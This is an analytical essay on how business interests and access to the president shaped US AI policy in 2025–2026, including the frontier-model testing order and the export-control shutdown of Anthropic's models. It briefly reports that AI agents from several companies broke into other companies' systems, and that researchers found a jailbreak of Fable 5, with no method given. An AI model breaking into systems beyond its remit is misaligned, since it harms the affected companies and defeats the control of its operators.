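MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. American policy mattered a great deal to him in May 2025, because the UAE needed US permission to import Nvidia's best chips. That month Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others then announced a 1-gigawatt project there, called Stargate UAE. The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026) reports that half of Stargate's planned 10 gigawatts is in the UAE, a figure that seems to include the entire campus.

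Two weeks before Trump's visit, a co-founder of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, had announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty takes in a real dollar for each digital one and can keep the interest on it. At 4 percent, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year for as long as the digital dollars stayed in circulation.

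The New York Times investigated both deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before the inauguration, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty denied any connection with the chip decisions.

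These payments raise a more direct conflict of interest than a gift to an inaugural committee, because the president's family could keep the money. But they are not evidence of structural power, which would lead Trump to favor MGX because the country needed its investment. The crypto deals gave him a private reason to favor it. To find out which reason mattered, a researcher would have to compare the UAE's treatment with that of another rich ally that had offered as much investment but had no business with his family.

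The Gulf projects also show a weakness in applying Lindblom's theory to AI. In his theory, a manufacturer could respond to a strict law by building elsewhere. An American AI company that wants to build in the Gulf needs export licenses for the chips, so it cannot easily escape the US government by leaving. A threat to build less would be more believable than a threat to leave.

### What each side can withhold

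| Who holds the lever | What it can give or withhold | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Land | Developers can also buy private land |
| Federal government | Permits | States, counties and utilities control many of the other approvals |
| Federal government | Grid connections | Federal regulators oversee interstate transmission, but states approve many lines and power plants |
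| Federal government | Chip exports and tariffs | Strict controls or high tariffs can also hurt American companies |
| Companies | Investment and economic growth | Companies must keep building to compete with each other |
| Companies | Computing and AI models for agencies | The government has several suppliers |

The government has a fairly strong bargaining position when several developers want the same federal site. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration held a competition for a 1-gigawatt data center at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina and chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease (National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026)). The lease was not final, so officials could still decline to sign it.

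Federal help with permits is valuable but limited. The Ohio campus entered FAST-41, a program that sets a timetable for federal reviews but doesn't waive environmental laws. Ohio's environmental agency still found one of SB Energy's water filings incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species.

The government has also lent money for power generation. In February 2026 the Energy Department closed $26.5 billion in loans to Georgia Power and Alabama Power for more than 16 gigawatts of generation, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*. Both utilities also serve millions of households, so only part of this lending helps AI. In November 2025 the department's chief of staff said the government planned to buy as many as 10 nuclear reactors, possibly with Japan's money (Bloomberg Government's *US to Own Nuclear Reactors Paid for by Japan Investment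 Fund* (2025)). If data centers needed less electricity than expected, the government would own expensive plants with too few customers.

The companies' hold over federal agencies seems weaker. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their AI assistants for $1. Agencies that build their work around a cheap product may struggle to switch later. But Trump's order to drop Anthropic's Claude gave some agencies six months to do so, which suggests that switching is slow but possible, and other American companies sell competing models. The government may therefore depend on the leading AI companies as a group, but not much on any one of them.

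### Investment, share prices and Jensen Huang's return

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Officials would lose less than that in any one year, since the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Growth figures are a better measure of the immediate effect. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 percent of the economy. He cautioned that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have produced some growth elsewhere.

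Trump has changed course for investors before. In April 2025 he paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days after a sharp fall in the bond market, and two days later his administration exempted computers, servers and chips. The pause fits Lindblom's theory well, because the market's reaction would have put pressure on him even if nobody had lobbied.

The clearest sign that officials worry about AI shares in particular came in November 2026. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia had accounted for 8 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in October, and had lost $1.5 trillion in value by November 20, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). The board said it would not take Huang back, but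 it reinstated him on November 23 after Trump and his advisers pressed the directors to change their minds. Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent that day, Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reported.

CNBC asked Trump whether the falling share price had influenced him, and he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term", according to *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026). He also worried that Huang might go to work for a Chinese company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to persuade the board, though he had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before, according to *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (Business Standard, 2026).

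Trump had other reasons to help. Huang is a friend, and his company had helped pay for the White House ballroom. Trump also reported owning between $12.5 million and $58 million in Nvidia investments at the end of 2025. The White House says outside managers run his portfolio with computer models that copy market indexes, and that he has no say in the portfolio's management. But he presumably knew about the Nvidia investments, since he had disclosed them in June. His answer to CNBC is good evidence that the share price mattered to him, but nobody can tell whether he would have done the same for an executive he disliked.

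The episode also shows how much power a president has over a company. Nvidia's directors reversed their decision about their own chief executive within days. The Hindustan Times commentary *Jensen Huang's bail-out will not be the AI boom's last* concludes that Huang and Trump now strengthen each other, and that Huang keeps his job only as long as Trump wants him to. The two men depended on each other, because Trump needed Nvidia's shares to recover and Huang needed Trump to get his job back.

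Export controls are the part of AI policy most at risk in this case. Congress was investigating whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China illegally. Before any of the inquiries had finished, Trump announced that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. But he also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its export-control compliance, according to Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'*. If that investigation finds violations, officials will have to decide whether to punish a company whose shares they have just tried to rescue.

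### Local votes against data centers

Voters have been much less protective of the industry. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 75 percent of likely Ohio voters said they would oppose a data center in their own community.

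Some towns compete for data centers, as Lindblom's theory predicts, but data centers create few permanent jobs for their cost. A campus planned for federal land in Paducah, Kentucky, would bring more than $100 billion of private investment and about 600 permanent jobs, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*. That is over $160 million per job. Data centers mostly benefit shareholders, chip suppliers and national growth figures, while the neighbors live with the noise and worry about their water and electricity bills. A president therefore has more reason to protect data centers than a town council does.

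Pike County, one of the poorest in Ohio, is an example of this. On November 18 its commissioners approved a nonbinding outline of a deal with SB Energy. The county would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years, and in return the company would pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings (Pike County, 2026). All but $120 million of that would depend on how many buildings were running. Residents packed a meeting on November 24 to object, and the county's lawyer said that "Nothing has been decided" (Tackett, 2026). The payments may be a good bargain for the county, but residents cannot judge that without an estimate of the taxes it would give up.

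State approvals also continued after the election. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio approves two major natural gas power plants for data centers* reported that the Ohio Power Siting Board approved two more gas plants for data centers on November 19. The local votes can block particular sites, but so far they have not stopped states from supporting construction elsewhere.

National politicians reacted to public anger about electricity prices. Newsday reported that Trump called technology companies to the White House in March 2026 and asked them to commit to providing their own power. The companies' agreement suggests that they did not hold all the leverage, but under the pledge they would pay more for construction without having to build less.

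The stock market's reaction to the midterm elections is closer to what Lindblom had in mind. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5 percent. Reuters reported that investors were worried about returns on AI spending and about whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. If so, voters chose politicians who might restrict the industry, and investors punished that choice before the new Congress had met. On December 4 the Nasdaq was slightly lower still.

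On November 20 the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence, urged Democrats to rule out public money for AI companies in any circumstances (Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026)). An early promise might make investors more careful, because they would not expect a rescue. But it would be hard to keep in a severe crash, when many people outside the industry could lose their jobs or savings if the government refused to help.

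### What would show that the government depends on the companies

Critics say officials have already begun to weaken rules to protect AI investors. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act a "covert bailout", meaning one that uses looser rules instead of public money. The Senate passed the bill in November 2026, but the House has not yet voted on it. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed its requirements for some data center debt that summer, and that the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents on November 12, a week after the sell-off.

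The liability measure is the most relevant to AI safety, because developers have a stronger reason to prevent damage from their models if they expect to pay for it. But Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer do not show that falling share prices caused the change. The White House presented it as an update to aging rules, and an administration that dislikes regulation might have proposed it in a rising market too. The permitting bill is even weaker evidence, since officials who only wanted more power plants would also support it.

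Some evidence suggests that the government does not depend on the companies. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models hurt one of the country's most valuable AI companies, and the antitrust suits against Google and Meta continued under Trump. Officials are evidently willing to hurt a single AI company when they have a reason to. They may be less willing to adopt a rule that lowers the value of the whole industry, and the Anthropic order does not show whether they would.

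Convincing evidence of dependence would be officials dropping a safety rule they had supported because they learned it might reduce investment. For example, the Commerce Department might draft a requirement for independent tests before a frontier model's release, and its own experts might conclude that the tests were worth the cost. If the White House then dropped the requirement because an economic adviser had warned that AI shares would fall, its memos and emails would show the reason. The evidence would be stronger if no company had yet complained, because lobbying or a donor's phone call could not then explain the decision.

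## Whether direct access to the president changed the rules for frontier AI

On May 21, 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order setting up voluntary government tests of frontier models before their release. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning, and press accounts disagree about whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also reached him before the cancellation. Twelve days later, Trump signed nearly the same order. The May draft leaked, so readers can compare the two texts to see what changed.

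### What officials had drafted

The order came from alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could fix their own software before hackers had similar tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the administration's response, largely because of the danger to banks.

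Under the draft executive order, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, a developer could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give federal agencies access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom it would choose together with the government. That period would end when the trusted partners got the model, so the public might have waited longer, although most news reports described the 90 days as running up to public release.

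Much of the draft dealt with the government's own computer networks rather than with regulating companies. In the Lawfare article *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered it about as modest as a federal response to frontier AI could be. Leading developers were already giving models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. But Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a developer that took part would release its models later than one that did not. They also doubted that CAISI could keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months.

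The companies were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored the voluntary tests, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Others in the industry wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. A senior White House official, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*, later said that all the companies had agreed to abide by the order. Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting access to their best hacking models, so a waiting period would probably have burdened them less than a rival that wanted to release a strong model immediately.

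### Who called Trump, and when

Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order. Earlier that week he told the officials drafting it that he could live with it, although he wanted a shorter window, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post story. He began to object on Wednesday night. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it" (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

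The Post described a larger role for Musk and Zuckerberg. Three people told the newspaper that technology leaders, including those two, had warned Trump that the tests could hold back AI. But one of the three said Musk and Zuckerberg spoke with Trump on Thursday afternoon, after he had told reporters that he was postponing the order. According to this account, Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not go forward.

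Musk called the Post's report false, writing on X that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. However, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

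The evidence about Sacks is good, because in every detailed account he raised objections with Trump before the cancellation. The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is much weaker. Musk and Meta had an interest in denying that they had stopped a safety measure, but one of the Post's own sources supports their version of the timing. If that source is right, the two men did not cause the postponement, though they may have made Trump more determined.

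Sacks told the president that government reviews would slow American companies down and help China. He warned that they could delay even small updates to existing models, and that a future administration could make the program compulsory. White House officials answered that minor updates would not have to wait and that the order would not bind a future president. Their second answer seems right, since a president who wanted compulsory testing could order it without a voluntary program to build on. But Sacks's warning also had merit, because a classified test and a trained staff would make compulsory testing much easier to introduce.

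Trump may not have needed much persuading. One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the industry's push succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office already agreed with it. Four people also told Politico that the ceremony was in trouble because several chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send someone more junior.

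Sacks's only obvious advantage over the people who lost that day was that he could get Trump on the phone. Donations do not explain the outcome, since OpenAI supported the order and lost despite Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million. Many of Trump's political allies lost as well. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just asked Trump to require tests of powerful models. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released the next day, 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing before release, though the exact figure deserves some caution because the institute campaigns for stricter rules.

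### What changed in the text

Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration it could not put off a framework forever. Sacks joined the decisive June 1 meeting by phone. Trump approved the new version that night, believing enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window, and signed it privately on June 2.

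The table compares the leaked draft with the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Clause | May draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: purpose | Lead in AI without heavy regulation, and work with companies on security | Same |
| Section 2: government systems | Secure federal networks, hire cybersecurity staff and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury | Same |
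| Section 3: agencies consulted | The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others | The Commerce secretary, through that director |
| Section 3(a): models covered | The NSA director decides, using classified tests | Same |
| Section 3(b): early access | Voluntary, for up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
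| Section 3(b): trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Same |
| Section 3(c): licensing | Nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing | Same |
| Section 4: crime | Prosecutors give priority to AI-assisted hacking | Same |
| Section 5: general provisions | Nobody gains a right to sue under the order | Same |

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, also identifies two notable differences. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". Sacks praised the signed order because it expressly forbids a licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

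Sacks's call probably led to the shorter window. He had asked the drafters for one before the cancellation but got it only afterward. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so 30 days may be too short to fix everything a powerful model finds, though the industry had wanted an even shorter window of 14 days.

Other gains credited to Sacks predate the call. In Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source said that Sacks had also secured a voluntary framework that covered only advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, had pushed for the clause against licensing. The May draft already contained all of this, with the licensing clause in the same words, so Sacks cannot have won these points by getting the ceremony cancelled, though he may have won them earlier in the drafting.

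The other change, which added the Commerce secretary, appears to have come from a dispute inside the government. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of AI models, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role. None of the accounts of the calls mentions who should lead the testing.

The cancellation also delayed the agencies' deadline for designing the voluntary framework by 12 days, from July 20 to August 1, because they had 60 days from the signing. A delay that short would normally be trivial, but the administration's first major intervention against a frontier model came before either date.

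### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards it considered strong enough for the general public. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI*. He did so the same day.

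Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a source at Anthropic said. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at Trump's direction, sent a letter a little after 5 p.m. He wrote that Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model.

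Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it could comply only by shutting the models off for everyone, which it did by about 10 p.m. Dario Amodei had called Lutnick after receiving the letter and realizing what it meant. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

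Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, said the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. The government argued that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had tested the company's first fixes and found them inadequate.

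Outsiders cannot judge this dispute without Amazon's report and the government's test results. But many experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way, and that nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak. If officials had demanded safeguards that no one could bypass, no company could have met that standard.

Jassy's call prompted the decision, but the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Amazon also had a great deal to lose by hurting Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion. It seems likely that Jassy was reporting a problem that worried him and that the officials he told were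 already looking for a reason to act.

Sacks denied that the export controls were related to the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown talked repeatedly with Lutnick and Cairncross. In late June, Lutnick let named organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He then withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

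In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms privately. The next company to receive such a letter therefore has no clear idea what would satisfy the government.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

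OpenAI had much better relations with the president than Anthropic did. Sam Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France on June 17, while Anthropic's models were still offline. Yet on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this should not become the long-term default. The restricted release lasted about two weeks.

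Donations and friendship did not exempt OpenAI, although they may have won it gentler treatment. Kahn noted in May that the government watched OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.5 less closely than it watched Mythos, even though British government testers had found the two models almost equally capable. The difference in June has a simpler explanation, since OpenAI negotiated before its release, while Anthropic's model was already on sale when officials objected to it.

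*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, describes what has emerged as a "de facto" licensing system. Under such a system, a company needs the government's permission to sell its product. An administration official came close to describing this in June, telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the program voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes much the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

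The order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the section that contains it. Lutnick acted under a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so he could block a model without violating the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the export letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for models that the public uses over the internet. A court might have agreed with him, but a lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than the 19 days Anthropic spent negotiating.

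"Licensing" therefore seems a fair word for what happened to the two companies in June. Whether the word still applies depends on the voluntary framework, which officials reportedly finished in early August and declined to publish. Conner noted in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share those models with foreign governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* complained that even most employees of AI companies lack the security clearances to learn how the system works.

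Sacks had warned in May that voluntary tests could turn into licensing. Within weeks the government imposed something like licensing, but through export controls, which Trump could have used whether or not he signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that, without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. It did, but not because the order was cancelled. If Trump had signed on May 21, the agencies would still have had until July 20 to design the framework, more than five weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

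### Why unwritten rules can favor people with access

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government has good reason to review models with dangerous hacking abilities. Her main question is whether officials follow a process with published thresholds and deadlines or use their discretion, which "rests on relationships". She cites encryption software, for which the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls for decades. This let companies work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

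If the government published a similar threshold for AI models and required any model above it to spend 30 days with federal testers, a developer could test its own model and plan the release. If its chief executive wanted an exemption, the president would have to change the rule for everyone or openly make an exception, and competitors would complain.

Without a published rule, a developer has to ask officials whether it may release a model and what they require. An executive who can reach a cabinet secretary gets an answer sooner. The executive can also use the call to raise doubts about a competitor's model, and the competitor may not learn what was said. If the government then treats two similar models differently, the company that fares worse has no written standard to cite in court. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "almost vibes-based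 system", according to PYMNTS.

The study of tariff exemptions gives this argument some support, although it measured money rather than phone calls. Donations seemed to matter only where officials had little outside oversight. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, sees a similar weakness in the June order, which relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

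Written rules also have drawbacks. Companies would lobby over the threshold, and a developer might build a model to score just below it. A rule can also become obsolete within months, and officials need a way to act quickly if a company releases something dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to publish the threshold and allow emergency exceptions, provided officials explained them in writing within a few days.

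Anthropic was out of favor with the president in 2026 but still got its models back in less than three weeks, largely by sending people to Washington who could explain how the models worked. Informal control therefore did not reward only the president's friends, but few smaller developers could send a co-founder and a team of engineers at a day's notice, or survive for long with their main product offline.

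### The self-regulatory body and the White House Accord

Over the summer the administration drafted another order, which called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that build the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The plan was Demis Hassabis's. He wanted to copy the stockbrokers' body, which writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The plan stalled in August after the calls from Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang.

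It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. An executive order probably could not force AI companies to join a similar body, so that body might have depended on their consent at first. It would still have given them common standards and an inspector that none of them controlled. The August calls are better evidence of executives' influence than the May calls, since Trump did not sign a similar order two weeks later.

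In late September Trump announced a much looser arrangement. AI agents from several companies had recently broken into other companies' systems, and Amodei, Musk and Altman had all called for more time to make AI safe. On September 29 Trump had lunch at the White House with the industry's leaders, sitting between Huang and Musk, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Afterward he posted a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI.

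Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai of Google. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but are not among the signatories, although both companies build AI models. NDTV Profit listed the four measures that each company agreed to adopt:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers.
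2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, called it a statement of principles.

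The best argument for the accord is that companies with very different views agreed to something specific. Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI, while Amodei had called for leading companies to slow down. All three accepted outside audits of their own companies. Anyone can now ask each company who its auditor is and which directors sit on the committee. The signatories also accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which would make it awkward for them to oppose a law with the same requirements. A company that skipped an audit it had publicly promised might even face a claim that it had deceived its customers, although the wording may be too vague for the claim to succeed.

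Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the president was not serious about the risks of AI. The accord's lack of detail about auditors supports his criticism. If each company picks and pays its own auditors, they will have the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. Without common standards, they can also choose an easy test. The accord also contains no rule about when a model is too dangerous to release. A company could adopt all four measures, learn that its model helps people make biological weapons, and release it without breaking any of them.

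The executives' access is not entirely to blame for this. Trump had promised that same day never to stifle the technology, and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". He might well have refused anything stronger even if no executive had ever called him. But three people at the lunch had reportedly helped to stop the self-regulatory body, and the accord leaves the companies to set standards without giving anyone the power to enforce them.

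### Records that would settle who decided

The most useful records on the May decision would be the White House phone logs for May 20 and 21 and the email that told guests about the postponement. If Musk and Zuckerberg called after that email was sent, their calls could not have caused the postponement. The logs might not include calls to Trump's personal phone, but the callers' own phone records would. The staff secretary's dated drafts, with comments, would show when 90 days became 30 and who proposed the change.

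The public cannot request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office. Congress can ask for them sooner, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but the White House could refuse and fight a subpoena in court. The companies' phone records may be easier to get, but they would show only who called and when, not what anyone said.

The Commerce Department's records on Anthropic should include its own evaluation of the models, Amazon's report, and notes of the calls from the five unnamed companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review would normally leave a record of what other departments thought, so there may be fewer records than usual.

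The test results from CAISI and the NSA would matter most. If they show that Fable 5 was much more dangerous than other models on sale at the time, officials had a good reason to single out Anthropic. If they show that other models gave the same help with hacking, as Anthropic said, the government would have to explain why it withdrew only Anthropic's model.

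## Whether election spending by AI companies worked in 2026

Election spending is easier to track than executives' phone calls to the president, which leave few public records. Super PACs must report what they spend, and every race has a result. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Many of their candidates won, but the biggest general-election bet lost, and neither network got quite what it wanted from the primary where they spent the most.

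### Leading the Future and the crypto model

Leading the Future wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Its main super PAC reported raising $75.1 million, almost all of it from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each) and Greg and Anna Brockman ($12.5 million each), according to Citation Needed's tracker page *Leading the Future*. In April 2026, the network claimed a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may consist of pledges and of gifts to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

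The main super PAC passes money to two others that buy the advertisements, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. A third, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who favor data centers.

The founders copied this design from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, and the two groups share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. That included $10 million attacking Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, and $40 million helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic who led the banking committee. Fairshake's side won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, according to CNBC's *What AI companies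 want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

In this model, a group raises a fund so large that every member of Congress hears about it. The group then spends heavily against a few opponents and supports friendly candidates in both parties, so that it has allies whoever wins. Fairshake spent $10 million against Porter. At that rate, a $125 million fund could attack only about a dozen of Congress's 535 members, so the model depends on the rest believing that they could also be targeted.

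The ads use whatever issue is likely to move voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. An ad from Public First's network similarly quoted Trump's praise for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the Los Angeles Times reported in June.

### Public First, Anthropic and Meta

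Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports stricter rules and has fought attempts to override state laws. But the two networks' policy positions are closer than their election fight suggests. Carson told CNBC that a comprehensive federal law could properly replace state laws. Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers, after Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken its penalties and reporting requirements.

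Public First's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that nobody use the money to influence any candidate's election, according to its announcement of the second gift (Anthropic, 2026).

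In February, many news outlets assumed that Anthropic's donation to Public First was paying for campaign advertisements. Anthropic did not disclose that the money could not be used to influence elections until a reporter asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because politicians thought it had more money for elections than it did.

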